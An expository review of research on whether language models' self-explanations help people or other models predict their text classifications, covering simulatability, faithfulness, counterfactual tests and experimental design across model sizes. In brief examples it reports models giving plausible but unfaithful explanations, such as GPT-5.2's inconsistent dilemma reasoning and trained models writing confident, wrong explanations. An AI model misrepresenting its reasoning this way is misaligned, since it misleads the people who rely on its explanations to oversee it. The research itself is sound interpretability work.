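# Do larger language models explain their text classifications in ways that let readers predict them?

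## What it means to predict a model's classification from its explanation

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of classes. For example, film reviews can be sorted into positive and negative, news articles into topics, and emails into spam and ordinary mail. A large language model can classify a text and also write a sentence or two explaining its choice. One way to test whether the explanation is useful is to ask someone to use it to predict how the model will classify another text.

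Suppose a model reads a review that calls a moment in a film "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gives the film 3 stars out of 10. The model labels the review negative and explains that the low star rating shows the reviewer's dislike. A second review is identical except that "worst" has become "wildest". A reader who relies on the explanation will expect the label to stay negative, because the explanation cites the rating and the rating has not changed. If the explanation had cited the word "worst" instead, the same reader would have had some reason to expect a positive label. Running the model on the second review shows whether the reader's prediction was correct. The original review is a real one from the film site IMDb. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise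 IMDb reviews until the opposite label applied, without needless changes, and one worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 stars to 8. The version that changes only "worst" and the model's explanation are invented for this example.

The *target model* is the model whose labels are being predicted, and a *self-explanation* is an explanation it writes for its own classification. The *reader*, who does the predicting, may be a person or a second language model. The reader has to predict the target model's label, even when it differs from the *gold label*, the class that the dataset counts as correct. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025), the language model DeepSeek-R1 labelled and explained 25,000 IMDb reviews and 7,458 news articles. Its labels matched the gold labels on 96.5% of the reviews and 84.7% of the articles. On the rest, a reader who chose the gold label would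 have predicted the model's label incorrectly. People easily give their own answer instead of the model's, so Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told participants to predict the answer of a "robot" and set aside their own beliefs about the right answer.

The *size* of a model is its parameter count, the number of numerical weights that training adjusts. A *model family* is a set of models from one developer that share a design and training recipe and differ mainly in size. For example, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from the Qwen 3 family, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Models from different developers differ in training data and much else besides size, so *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026)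 compared sizes only within a family.

### Simulatability, faithfulness and plausibility

*Simulatability* is how accurately a reader can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) used an earlier, stricter definition, under which a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. No language model meets that standard. At one multiplication a second, a person would need about nineteen years to take the smallest Qwen 3 model through a single word. In later work, the person still has to reproduce the model's output but can use an explanation to do it.

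Simulatability is easy to confuse with faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and *plausibility* as how convincing the explanation is to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds a third property, *utility*, which is whether the explanation helps its user reach some goal. Simulatability is utility when the goal is to predict the model's classification.

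An explanation can have any of these properties without the others. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest example of an explanation that is only faithful, which is a printout of the model's raw weights. The printout describes the model perfectly, since a computer that runs the weights will reproduce every output, but no person can predict anything from it.

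Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the reverse case, in which a system explains its output by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with this system because the highlighted punctuation alerts them to errors, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind users who must judge whether the output is right, but in a task with two classes the highlighting would also help a reader predict the output. A reader who can classify the review unaided and has noticed the pattern would only need to reverse their own answer whenever punctuation is highlighted.

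A plausible explanation can also lead readers to predict the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues presented OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with a traffic dilemma in which carrying straight on kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model chose to carry straight on, explaining that with equal numbers on both sides it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. A reader who accepts that reason will expect the same choice if the men and women change places, but in that case the model chose to swerve. People's ratings of explanations do little to identify such cases. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked users to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output, and then checked whether higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. On film reviews, an explanation rated 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy somewhere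 between a loss of 2.9 and a gain of 5.2 percentage points. There could be a small association, since the range includes zero, but ratings can't substitute for testing readers' predictions. Chen and colleagues likewise found no correlation between plausibility and the precision of readers' predictions.

An explanation does not need to describe sensible behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This rule is a poor policy, but an accurate statement of it is an excellent explanation because anyone can apply it to see where the model will refuse too much or too little.

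Researchers disagree about how simulatability relates to faithfulness. Chen and colleagues call simulatability a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be human. Mayne and colleagues use improved prediction as their measure of faithfulness, because they hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, define faithfulness as an internal property of the explanation and simulatability as its usefulness to somebody. It is reasonable to expect a faithful explanation to help prediction if the reader can understand it. Inferring faithfulness from good prediction is much weaker, because an explanation can also help by supplying facts about the task. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measured how much of the help is of this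 kind. Their target models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and the reader, another language model, had to predict the answer to a further question on the same passage. When the reader saw the step-by-step reasoning that a Llama model had written for the first question, its accuracy in predicting that Llama model rose by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning raised its accuracy in predicting other models by 18.2 points on average. Roughly three quarters of the benefit therefore carried over to models that had not written the explanation, so the benefit may have come mostly from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

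### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed both standard tests of simulatability, as simple experiments with people, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In *forward simulation*, the reader receives an input and an explanation and must state the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For the sports film, the reader would see the original review and the sentence about the low star rating, and would have to answer "negative". The weakness of this test is that the explanation can nearly give away the answer, as it does in this example.

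Hase and Bansal therefore changed the procedure. Their users first studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations, then predicted the model's outputs for a set of new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. Any improvement had to come from the explanations, and users never saw explanations for the inputs they were predicting. Both procedures are called forward simulation, so a reported forward simulation score may come from either one, although they differ greatly in difficulty.

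In *counterfactual simulation*, the reader sees an input, the model's output and the explanation, and must predict the output on a changed version of the input, as with "worst" and "wildest". Doshi-Velez and Kim mainly had in mind a different task, in which the person says what would have to change for the model to give some other output. Hase and Bansal instead supplied the edited input and asked people to predict the output, because predictions are easier to collect on a large scale than creative edits. The usual score is the *simulatability gain*, which is the reader's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy when they see everything except the explanation.

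Two items from Hase and Bansal's experiment illustrate what an explanation must tell users if they are to predict a model's label. The model, a small neural network rather than a modern language model, labelled the line "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. An edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and altered a few other words, and users had to say whether the label would change. Without explanations, three of six answers were right. One explanation method listed "funny" and "moment", which both survived the edit, as the words that pushed the label towards positive. With this method or a second one that also picked out "funny", five of six answers were right. Users did less well on another item. The model labelled a line about a "bittersweet" film "rich with human events" as positive, and an edit that included changing "bittersweet" to "teary" made the label negative.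 One method had named "bittersweet" as the condition for the positive label, but users couldn't tell from this what the label would be without the word. Only seven of thirteen answers were right across the methods. In the whole experiment, which collected more than 2,100 responses from 32 students, no method clearly improved prediction on the film reviews, though the margins of error were wide.

Those explanations came from separate algorithms. Chen and colleagues applied the counterfactual test to explanations that language models write in free text. In their example, a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader will infer that the model would also say penguins can fly, and the model's actual answer about penguins shows whether the explanation led the reader to the right prediction.

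### Why size might matter, and why it might not

A larger model is usually better at the classification task, which could make its decisions easier to put into words. A weak model may label reviews using a mix of cues that a person would not recognise as a reason. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, reports a similar conjecture by Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Olah suggested that models without the capacity for the right concepts use confused ones, that stronger models have clearer concepts, and that models well beyond human performance may use concepts that are clear but alien. The conjecture grew out of work on image recognition. In the discussion under *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah called it a vague intuition, and fellow researcher Neel Nanda doubted that it holds for language, where the very smallest networks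 are easier to interpret than large ones. The conjecture is also about a network's internal concepts, and written explanations might not follow the same pattern.

A second possible advantage is that a more capable writer might name the exact phrase that settled the label, or state a condition such as "a low rating outweighs the praise". Fluency alone seems to help the reader little. Hong and Roth compared a template that quoted the most influential sentence of a passage with a language model's fluent rewriting of evidence chosen by the same selection method. The template raised the reader's accuracy by 9.9 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the target model, and the rewriting raised it by 1.7 to 2.4.

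Larger models might also have more accurate information about their own decisions. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's self-explanations helped readers more than explanations by outside models that had given the same answer, even when the outside model was stronger. They take this as a sign that a model has some privileged access to how it decides. If that access improves with size, explanations should too. Kalyvas and colleagues make a related argument about models that must edit a text so that their own label for it changes. To succeed, a model has to find the parts of the text that support its label and change them enough, which they regard as partly a matter of capacity.

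But larger models may mainly write better-sounding reasons. "The overall tone is negative" is true of nearly every negative review, so it doesn't help the reader of the sports-film example with "wildest", however well a model phrases it. More specific explanations can also mislead. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), additional training led models to write confident, specific explanations that were often wrong, which helped the weaker reader models but misled the stronger ones. Although the cause there was training rather than size, a larger model that is good at giving specific detail could mislead its readers in the same way.

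Some decision rules may also be too complex to state. If a model weighs a review's star rating against sarcasm, genre and a comparison with the director's last film, its rule may not fit into a paragraph. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation is an approximation and so loses information. Olah, in a comment on Hubinger's post, expected the concepts of very strong models to be useful to those who master them but to take "more and more effort to understand". Mayne and colleagues' results on predicting people's incomes hint at this difficulty. An explanation was about 1.4 times as likely to mislead every reader model when the changed input differed in education, and about 1.25 times as likely when it differed in occupation, with no increase for sex, race or age. They suggest that models struggle to explain how they use the features that matter most to the task.

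Finally, when a model is very accurate, its explanations can add little to a reader's ability to predict it. If DeepSeek-R1 agrees with the gold label on 96.5% of film reviews, a reader who judges every review correctly and ignores the explanations will predict the model 96.5% of the time, so explanations can add at most 3.5 percentage points. Poché and colleagues found something similar with language models as readers. On IMDb reviews, the readers' predictions almost always matched the gold labels, with or without explanations. A larger model could therefore be easier to predict than a smaller one even though its explanations help less.

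## Choosing the classification tasks and the inputs to predict

Suppose a small model labels 80% of film reviews correctly and a larger one labels 95% correctly. A reader who would also label 95% correctly predicts each model's labels without seeing any explanations, simply by giving the label that seems right. If the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the models' mistakes, the reader will match the small model on 77% of the reviews and the larger model on 90.5%. These figures include the few reviews that reader and model both get wrong, since with only two classes their wrong labels are the same. The larger model therefore looks much more predictable even without explanations.

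The simulatability gain is the reader's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it, the *no-explanation baseline*. Subtracting the baseline removes the larger model's advantage but gives the smaller model one, because explanations can add up to 23 percentage points for the smaller model and only 9.5 for the larger. An easy task can therefore make the larger model's explanations falsely appear better or worse than the smaller model's, depending on which score the experimenter reports.

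Harder tasks reduce the problem but don't remove it. In experiments by Mayne and colleagues, readers who saw no explanations correctly predicted the smallest Qwen 3 model's answers on 65.7% of inputs and the largest model's on 71.2%. For Gemma 3, the figure rose from 63.8% for the smallest model to 71.0% for the largest. Greater accuracy on the task can't fully explain these increases, because the largest Qwen model matched the gold labels less often than a model a quarter of its size (55.1% against 62.3%).

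### Readers who solve the task themselves

The *task prior* is what a reader already knows about the right answer before seeing any explanation. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-phase test that shows the influence of this prior. The readers are language models. The reader first gets a description of the task, with or without a general explanation of the target model. It then studies 20 texts with the labels the target model gave them, with or without an explanation of each label. Finally, it predicts the target model's labels for 20 new texts. As in Hase and Bansal's procedure, it gets no explanations for these.

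The explanations list *concepts*, which are patterns in the target model's internal activity, each described by the words that trigger it most strongly. In a task that sorts biographies by occupation, one concept is described as "attorneys, attorney, lawyers, lawyer, counsel". The target model had classified half of the 40 texts correctly and half wrongly, so a reader can't score well just by knowing the right answers. When OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was the reader and could see the class names, explanations made no measurable difference.

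Poché and colleagues repeated and extended this test in 2026. They used film reviews from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes, news articles sorted by topic (AG News), biographies sorted by occupation (BIOS), and short messages sorted by emotion (Emotion and GoEmotions). BIOS and GoEmotions have 28 classes each, so each test on them covered only three, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. The readers were four language models with up to 15 billion parameters (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B). Each dataset had a single ready-made classifier as its target model, so the study can't be used to compare target models of different sizes. No humans served as readers, and a separate language model, not the target, wrote the explanations.

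The most basic prompt contained only the task description and the class names. A second prompt added the 20 examples with the target model's labels. Other prompts also contained concepts, scores for how much each word contributed to a label, or a written reason for each example's label. On several datasets, readers scored above 0.7 with the most basic prompt, even though they had seen none of the target model's labels.

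A score of 0.7 is more surprising than it looks, because the reader must predict many of the target model's errors to reach it. If the target model classified 50 of 100 test texts correctly, a reader who always gives the gold label matches it on only those 50 and scores 0.5. To score 0.7, the reader must match the target model on 70 texts. Even a reader who matches all 50 correct labels must also match 20 of the 50 errors (40%). A reader who matches only 45 of the correct labels must match 25 errors (50%).

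Readers who know nothing about the target model can predict its errors only by making the same ones. For example, a surgeon's biography that focuses on clinics and patient care might lead both the target model and the reader to answer "physician". Some gold labels may also be wrong or doubtful, and the reader and the target model could both choose a better one. Balancing the target model's errors and correct answers therefore removes the advantage of knowing the gold label, but readers who tend to answer as the target model does still have an advantage.

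On the IMDb reviews, for example, the readers nearly always gave the gold label. Because the texts were balanced, the readers matched the target model on only about half of them, between 45% and 53% whatever the prompt contained.

Across all the datasets, concepts raised the scores of Qwen, Gemma and Phi by one to three percentage points in most cases. Adding written reasons to the labelled examples did not reliably raise the score of any of the four readers. Llama scored lower when the labelled examples came with explanations. Any two prompts led to the same predictions on 77% to 90% of the texts.

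The content of the explanations seemed to matter little. In the dentist, physician and surgeon test, one method listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a concept counting against "dentist", while another listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as a concept counting for it. The second description is much more informative, but the average score was 0.712 with either method. Poché and colleagues also tried telling the reader to reproduce the classifier's output even where the reader would disagree with it, and this generally lowered the scores.

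Poché and colleagues suggest that the explanations may contain little that the reader doesn't already know, or that the reader may ignore useful information because solving the task is easier. They write that their observations "do not establish that explanations are unused". This caution is justified, because an explanation that supports the answer the reader was already going to give leaves the prediction unchanged, even if the reader took it into account. Their readers were also fairly small models working without step-by-step reasoning, on datasets they had probably seen in training.

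The clearest gains from explanations came on GoEmotions. In one test, the reader had to separate anger, annoyance and neutral messages, and in another, admiration, approval and caring. These labels are easy to confuse, and the target model's F1 score on the dataset was only 0.541 (F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect). Readers without explanations scored lower here than on other datasets, which left more room for explanations to help. Two groups of emotions are too few to support a general rule, but the result fits the idea that explanations matter more when the reader can't work out the answer without them.

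### Hiding the class names

One remedy is to hide what the classes mean. *ConSim* replaced "surgeon" with "Class_0" and the other occupations with similar codes. A reader who recognises a surgeon's biography then has to work out the right code from the examples and explanations. With the class names hidden, explanations clearly improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions.

Poché and colleagues checked where this improvement came from by adding a deliberately empty explanation method. Its only concepts were the class names, so it explained the label "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon". When the class names were visible, it raised the Qwen reader's score by only 0.002 over no explanation. When they were hidden, it beat all six real concept methods, scoring on average 0.022 higher than the best of them and 0.138 higher than no explanation.

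The empty method did so well because it told the reader that Class_0 means surgeon, which let the reader go back to classifying biographies as before. This is *label leakage*, in which an explanation reveals the class without showing how the model decides. Replacing the class names inside the explanations wouldn't fully solve it, since synonyms also reveal the class. For example, the concept "attorneys, attorney, lawyers, lawyer, counsel" is a real explanation, but it also identifies the code for attorney almost perfectly.

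Self-explanations would probably leak even more. A language model usually needs the real class names to do the task, and its explanation will tend to repeat them. An experimenter could replace "negative" with "Class_1", but a sentence such as "the reviewer clearly disliked the film" would still reveal the code. If larger models state the class more plainly, hiding the names would raise their scores for doing so, and this would look like insight into their decisions. When comparing model sizes, it is safer to keep the names visible and choose tasks in which knowing them is not enough to determine the answer. An experimenter who does hide them needs the empty method as a baseline, because an explanation that helps readers no more than the bare class name has not been shown to convey anything about the model.

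Poché and colleagues recommend such a baseline whenever class names are hidden. They also recommend choosing tasks that are new or semantically difficult, and including a larger share of the target model's errors than would occur naturally. They advise using several language models as readers, preferably strong ones, and reporting each one's results separately. They ask for enough repetitions to give stable estimates, and for effect sizes alongside statistical significance.

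### Tasks with room for an explanation

In a suitable task, reasonable people could disagree about the labels, but the target model assigns them consistently. The explanation can then convey how this particular model separates the labels.

Sentiment classification in its usual form is the weakest choice, as the IMDb results show. It becomes more useful if the experimenter keeps only mixed reviews, or asks for a star rating instead of "positive" or "negative". A reader can tell that a review is favourable without knowing whether the model would give it three stars or four. Using recent reviews would prevent the model from having memorised the gold labels, but it wouldn't make the sentiment harder to judge.

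The boundaries between categories are more disputed in topic classification. An article about a chip maker's profits could count as business or technology. A model might explain that it classifies company results as business whatever the company makes, and a reader could apply that rule to the next such article. The reader learns nothing from articles that clearly belong to one topic, such as match reports.

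In natural language inference, the model labels whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the first sentence might be "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" and the second "A man is performing for an audience". One model might label this pair an implication, while another might choose "neither" because the man could be rehearsing. This task is promising because it is hard to guess from a single label how much a model will assume. Pairs that openly contradict each other are as easy to predict as the clearest film reviews.

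Emotion tasks offer many such borders, but 28 classes are too many for a reader to learn in one sitting. Poché and colleagues chose their groups of three from a table that counts how often the target model gave each label to texts of each gold class. They prioritized classes that the model confused often relative to how common the classes were. Each target model will have its own pattern of confusion, so a group chosen from one model's table will lead that model to make more errors than the others. A study that compares several models should therefore choose groups using all the models together or a model that is not in the comparison.

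Mayne and colleagues used database records written out as sentences instead of ordinary texts. One of their tasks describes an employee's age, job, salary and commute, and asks whether the employee is likely to leave the company soon. The gold label does little to help a reader predict a model's answer, because the 18 target models were right between 33.8% and 61.7% of the time, and random guessing would give about 50%. The reader has to predict the model's opinion about employees, which the model can state directly in its explanation.

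Another practical advantage of records is that an experimenter can count exactly how many features differ between two of them. But records are unlike the texts people usually want to classify. A record has about ten features, each already in words, so an explanation that names two or three covers a good part of the input. A film review has no such list, and its tone or irony may matter more than anything an explanation can name. Good results on records may therefore not carry over to reviews.

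Some real texts also leave readers without a strong prior. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had people predict the outputs of models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Most people can judge whether a guest liked a hotel, but they have much less to go on when judging whether the review is genuine.

A drawback of disputable labels is that readers may disagree about what an explanation implies. Chen and colleagues asked people to infer a model's answers to yes-or-no factual questions and which of two replies to a post it would prefer. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.504 for the factual questions and 0.265 for the preferences. When readers disagree this much, a study needs more of them to detect the same effect.

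No single task can represent text classification in general. Mayne and colleagues measured *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG), the gain from explanations divided by the largest possible gain, and it ranged from 6.0% to 42.8% between datasets. *Would this change your answer?* cites a similar warning from Hase and Potts (2026). One method produced an improvement of 35 percentage points when the experimenters had planted a hint in the prompt, but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. A comparison of model sizes should therefore include several kinds of task and report the results for each task separately.

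### Selecting the texts

Adding extra errors is simple with one target model but harder with two. Suppose that, on the same 1,000 reviews, the small film-review model makes 200 errors and the larger one makes 50, and that both models misclassify 40 of the reviews. If the experimenter gave each model its own balanced set, the two sets would differ in more than the model, because the larger model's errors would come from more unusual reviews, including some with wrong gold labels.

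Testing both models on the same reviews does not solve the problem either. Suppose the set contains the 210 reviews that at least one model got wrong and 210 that both got right. The larger model is right on 88% of these and the small one on 52%, so a reader who always guesses the gold label will again predict the larger model more accurately.

A fairer comparison uses the 40 reviews that both models got wrong and 40 that both got right. Because there are only two classes, the models gave the same label to each of these reviews. A reader who sees no explanations and doesn't know which model is which is therefore equally likely to predict either one correctly, so any difference that appears with explanations must come from the explanations or from chance. In a counterfactual test, the models must agree on both the original text and the changed one. This selection leaves out the reviews on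 which the models differ, where the larger model's explanations may help readers most. Those reviews should be analyzed separately, with their own no-explanation baseline.

Before collecting explanations, the experimenter should measure that baseline on a small sample for every target model. There is no fixed limit, but any difference between model sizes has to fit between the baseline and 100%. Mayne and colleagues' readers started between 64% and 75%. Hong and Roth reported little gain for one reader on follow-up questions with supporting facts added, and attributed this to a baseline of 0.627, the highest of any question set. That baseline still left 37 points to gain, but the added facts may already have supplied the information the reader would have got from the explanation. A baseline can therefore be too high to be useful even when it is far below 100%.

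If the baseline is too high, the remedy is to change the kind of text. Deleting the individual texts that trial readers predicted correctly is risky. Some texts will remain only because a reader guessed badly, and the next reader will do better on them with or without an explanation. If the experimenter reuses the trial predictions as the baseline, that improvement will look like a benefit of the explanations. The experimenter can avoid this error by collecting new predictions both with and without explanations.

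The trial should also reveal target models that give almost every input in a dataset the same label, as the smallest Qwen 3 model did. A reader who has seen one of its labels can predict most of the others without an explanation. Under the usual baseline, in which readers see the model's first answer, this model showed the smallest gain from explanations in its family. It showed the largest when Mayne and colleagues used a baseline in which readers had not seen that answer. Tasks on which a small model always gives the same answer should be left out of the comparison or reported separately.

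Finally, each target model should label each text several times, because even a perfect explanation can't make a label fully predictable if it changes from one run to the next. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest NSG a reader could reach by always predicting the model's most frequent answer. This limit was 77.8% for the largest Qwen 3 model and 91.0% for the largest Gemma 3 model, so comparing raw NSG between the two families would partly measure how consistent their answers are.

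### How far a counterfactual input may lie from the original

A reader can apply the sports-film explanation, that the low star rating shows dislike, to the same review with one phrase changed or to another review with a low rating. If the new text instead praises a restaurant for winning its first Michelin star, the explanation suggests that one star is bad, and the reader must decide whether the model will treat a Michelin star as an honour. The test is then about the model's knowledge of restaurants.

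Mayne and colleagues illustrate this problem with a real example from Chen and colleagues. A model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the reader has to guess what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, because the explanation doesn't mention the bill.

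Chen and colleagues' rule for such gaps is that readers should follow the explanation wherever it applies and fill in what is missing with ordinary human knowledge. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, the reader should infer that it will answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. A model that doesn't class pigs as omnivores could answer "no" and still be consistent with its explanation, but checking for such differences on every question would take too long. If the explanation implies no answer, the rule is to drop the question. Readers still disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether an explanation comparing the lifespans of monkeys and humans implies an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?"

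The rule is reasonable for judging a single explanation but causes problems when comparing model sizes. Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions to suit each explanation, and readers could infer an answer to only 53% to 59% of the factual ones. Models that give different explanations are therefore tested on different questions. A model that gives narrow explanations might be scored only on easy questions and appear highly predictable. To compare sizes, the experimenter should choose the changed inputs before seeing any explanation and use the same ones for every model.

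Mayne and colleagues chose the inputs to predict without reference to the explanations. They sorted numbers such as age into bands and looked for pairs of real records that differed in at most two features. They required each record to have at least ten such neighbours, with mixed gold labels. When they tested the largest Qwen 3 model on records that were further apart, NSG fell steadily with distance. Distance must therefore be the same for every target model, or its effect on NSG will look like a difference in explanations.

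Using real records also avoids impossible inputs. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at or after the age of 40. A model's label for such a patient is little evidence of how it classifies real patients.

Film reviews have no list of features to count, so how far a new review is from the original is a matter of judgement. A workable rule is to change one or two things that could affect the label, such as the rating or a strong phrase, and leave the rest unchanged. A second person can then check that the new review is believable and that predicting its label requires only facts found in the review or the explanation.

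Researchers disagree about whether to change one feature of an input or several at once. Mayne and colleagues object to single changes because they can't test how a model weighs features against one another. *Would this change your answer?* filters out edits that alter several things, because nobody can tell which alteration had the effect. Each approach suits a different kind of explanation. A single change can test the claim that the rating mattered, but testing the claim that a low rating outweighs praise takes two changes. An experimenter can include both kinds of edit and record which is which.

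The set also needs both edits that change the target model's label and edits that don't. If the label nearly always stays the same, a reader can succeed by repeating the original answer. If every edit reverses the gold label, as in the revised IMDb reviews that Kaushik and colleagues collected, a reader can succeed by judging the new text and ignoring the model. Mayne and colleagues found that readers without explanations expected too much change. When the target model kept its label, these readers wrongly predicted a new one in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the reader. With explanations, the range fell to 12% to 20%. Part of the measured benefit therefore came from leading readers to expect the same label, and a set with many unchanged labels gives this part more weight.

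The edits that leave the label unchanged should be ones that readers might expect to change it. *Would this change your answer?* obtained such edits by having a language model investigate surprising behaviour in other models. The investigator proposed edits to the prompt that might remove the behaviour, and the target model answered each version 30 times. An edit counted as effective if it moved the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved it by 15 or less. Since the investigator had thought even the ineffective edits worth trying, a reader couldn't dismiss them at a glance. For film reviews, changing "worst" to "wildest" is a good test if the label stays negative, because many readers would expect it to change.

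## Choosing the models and asking them for explanations

If explanations from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model help readers more than those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cause may be the developers' training methods rather than the models' sizes. A comparison of sizes therefore has to use models from the same family.

### Sizes, families and product tiers

Models from one family can still differ in more than size, because developers often release several versions of each size. After training a model on large amounts of text, developers teach it to follow instructions and hold a conversation in a stage called *post-training*. Mayne and colleagues tested saved versions of the Olmo 3 model from different points in its training and found signs that its explanations became more faithful during post-training, although its size stayed the same. An experimenter who compares a small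 model from one release with a large model from the next may therefore mistake the effect of better post-training for an effect of size.

Even the parameter count can be ambiguous. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared three Qwen 3 models called 4B, 30B-A3B and 235B-A22B. The 4B model uses all of its 4 billion parameters for every word. The other two are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, about 3 billion in the 30B model and 22 billion in the 235B model. The 30B model has over seven times as many parameters as the 4B model but does less computation per word. Leaving such models out is simplest, but an experimenter who includes them should report both the total parameters and the number used per word.

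Commercial tiers such as "mini" and "pro" are not a substitute for parameter counts. They rank a company's products by price and ability, and companies mostly don't publish the models' sizes. Outsiders can't tell whether a "pro" model is twice as large as the "mini" or twenty times as large, or whether it was also trained differently. Models in different tiers can also come from different releases. For example, the GPT-5 models that Mayne and colleagues tested include GPT-5 nano and the later GPT-5.2. Customers can still compare tiers to learn whether the more expensive product gives more useful explanations. Testing the effect of size requires models with published parameter counts, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

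Two model sizes are too few, because a single model may behave oddly. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, tested Qwen2.5 models on natural language inference. The 7B model classified 87.4% of the sentence pairs correctly, the 14B model 69.5%, the 32B model 88.4% and the 72B model 78.8%. Testing only the 7B and 14B models would suggest that accuracy falls steeply with size, while testing only the 14B and 32B models would suggest that it rises steeply. Three or four sizes make an odd model easier to spot, and a second model family shows whether the trend holds beyond one developer's models.

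### Numeric precision

*Quantization* shrinks a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which makes the numbers less exact. At the usual 16 bits, a model with 72 billion parameters takes up about 144 gigabytes of memory, and one with 7 billion takes up about 14. At 4 bits, the larger model needs about 36 gigabytes. Someone with a single 80-gigabyte graphics card might quantize the largest model and run the smaller ones at 16 bits, but then the models would differ in precision as well as size.

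Wang and colleagues measured how quantization affects self-explanations. They ran four Qwen2.5 models and two Llama 3 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, at full precision and with three quantization methods at 4 or 8 bits. The models explained their labels in free text and also edited inputs so that their own label would change. Quantization usually did modest harm, lowering the quality of the explanations by up to 4.4% on average and their faithfulness by up to 3.9%.

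Individual models sometimes changed far more. In one faithfulness test, the experimenters add a hint that favours some answer, and an explanation fails if the hint changes the model's answer but the explanation doesn't mention it. On the sentence pairs, the 14B Qwen model's explanations passed 90.0% of the time at full precision and 41.8% of the time with one of the 4-bit methods. The 7B model's passed 90.2% of the time at full precision. Quantizing only the 14B model this way would therefore have made it look much less faithful than the 7B model. Checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the 4-bit version labelled more pairs correctly than the full-precision version (78.5% against 69.5%).

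Wang and colleagues also asked 48 native English speakers to rate explanations from the 7B, 32B and 72B Qwen models. Each person rated 15 explanations from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and for coherence. For free-text reasons at full precision, trustworthiness hardly varied with size (3.47, 3.41 and 3.38). For edited inputs at full precision, the 72B model scored 4.30 and the 7B model scored 3.90. The 72B model scored only 2.92 to 3.40 when quantized, so quantizing it alone would have reversed the ranking.

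These averages are rough. The 720 sets of ratings covered 24 combinations of model, precision and explanation type, or about 30 each, and a few quantized versions scored higher than the originals. The participants did not predict the models' outputs, so the study can't show whether quantization makes a model harder to predict from its explanations. Wang and colleagues also had three language models rate the same material, but the models could not replace the human raters because their scores had no statistically significant correlation with the human ones.

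Running every model at full precision is safest. Quantizing them all the same way is second best, because the smaller models in this study tended to lose more faithfulness than the larger ones, which would exaggerate any advantage of size. An experimenter who has to quantize can run the smallest model with and without quantization to see how much faithfulness it loses.

### Training that changes the explanations

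Training can change a model's explanations much more than quantization usually does, again without changing its size. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) worked with two Tulu 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The models did natural language inference and classified short messages by sentiment and news by topic. In the simplest version of the task, the model then had to name the word that mattered most for its label. The explanation counted as faithful if blanking out that word changed the label.

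To build training examples, Doi and colleagues blanked out each word of a text in turn and recorded how far the probability of the model's label fell. They used the word that caused the largest fall as the correct explanation. Training on 50,000 such examples from the sentiment task raised the share of faithful explanations from 12.0% to 30.0% for the 7B model and from 14.0% to 25.5% for the 13B model, which put the smaller model ahead. The 7B model's 30% is close to the result for the blanking procedure itself, whose chosen words changed that model's label in only 34% of a sample of training texts, because many messages contain more than one clue. On news topics, however, the 7B model's score fell from 24.8% to 19.9% after training.

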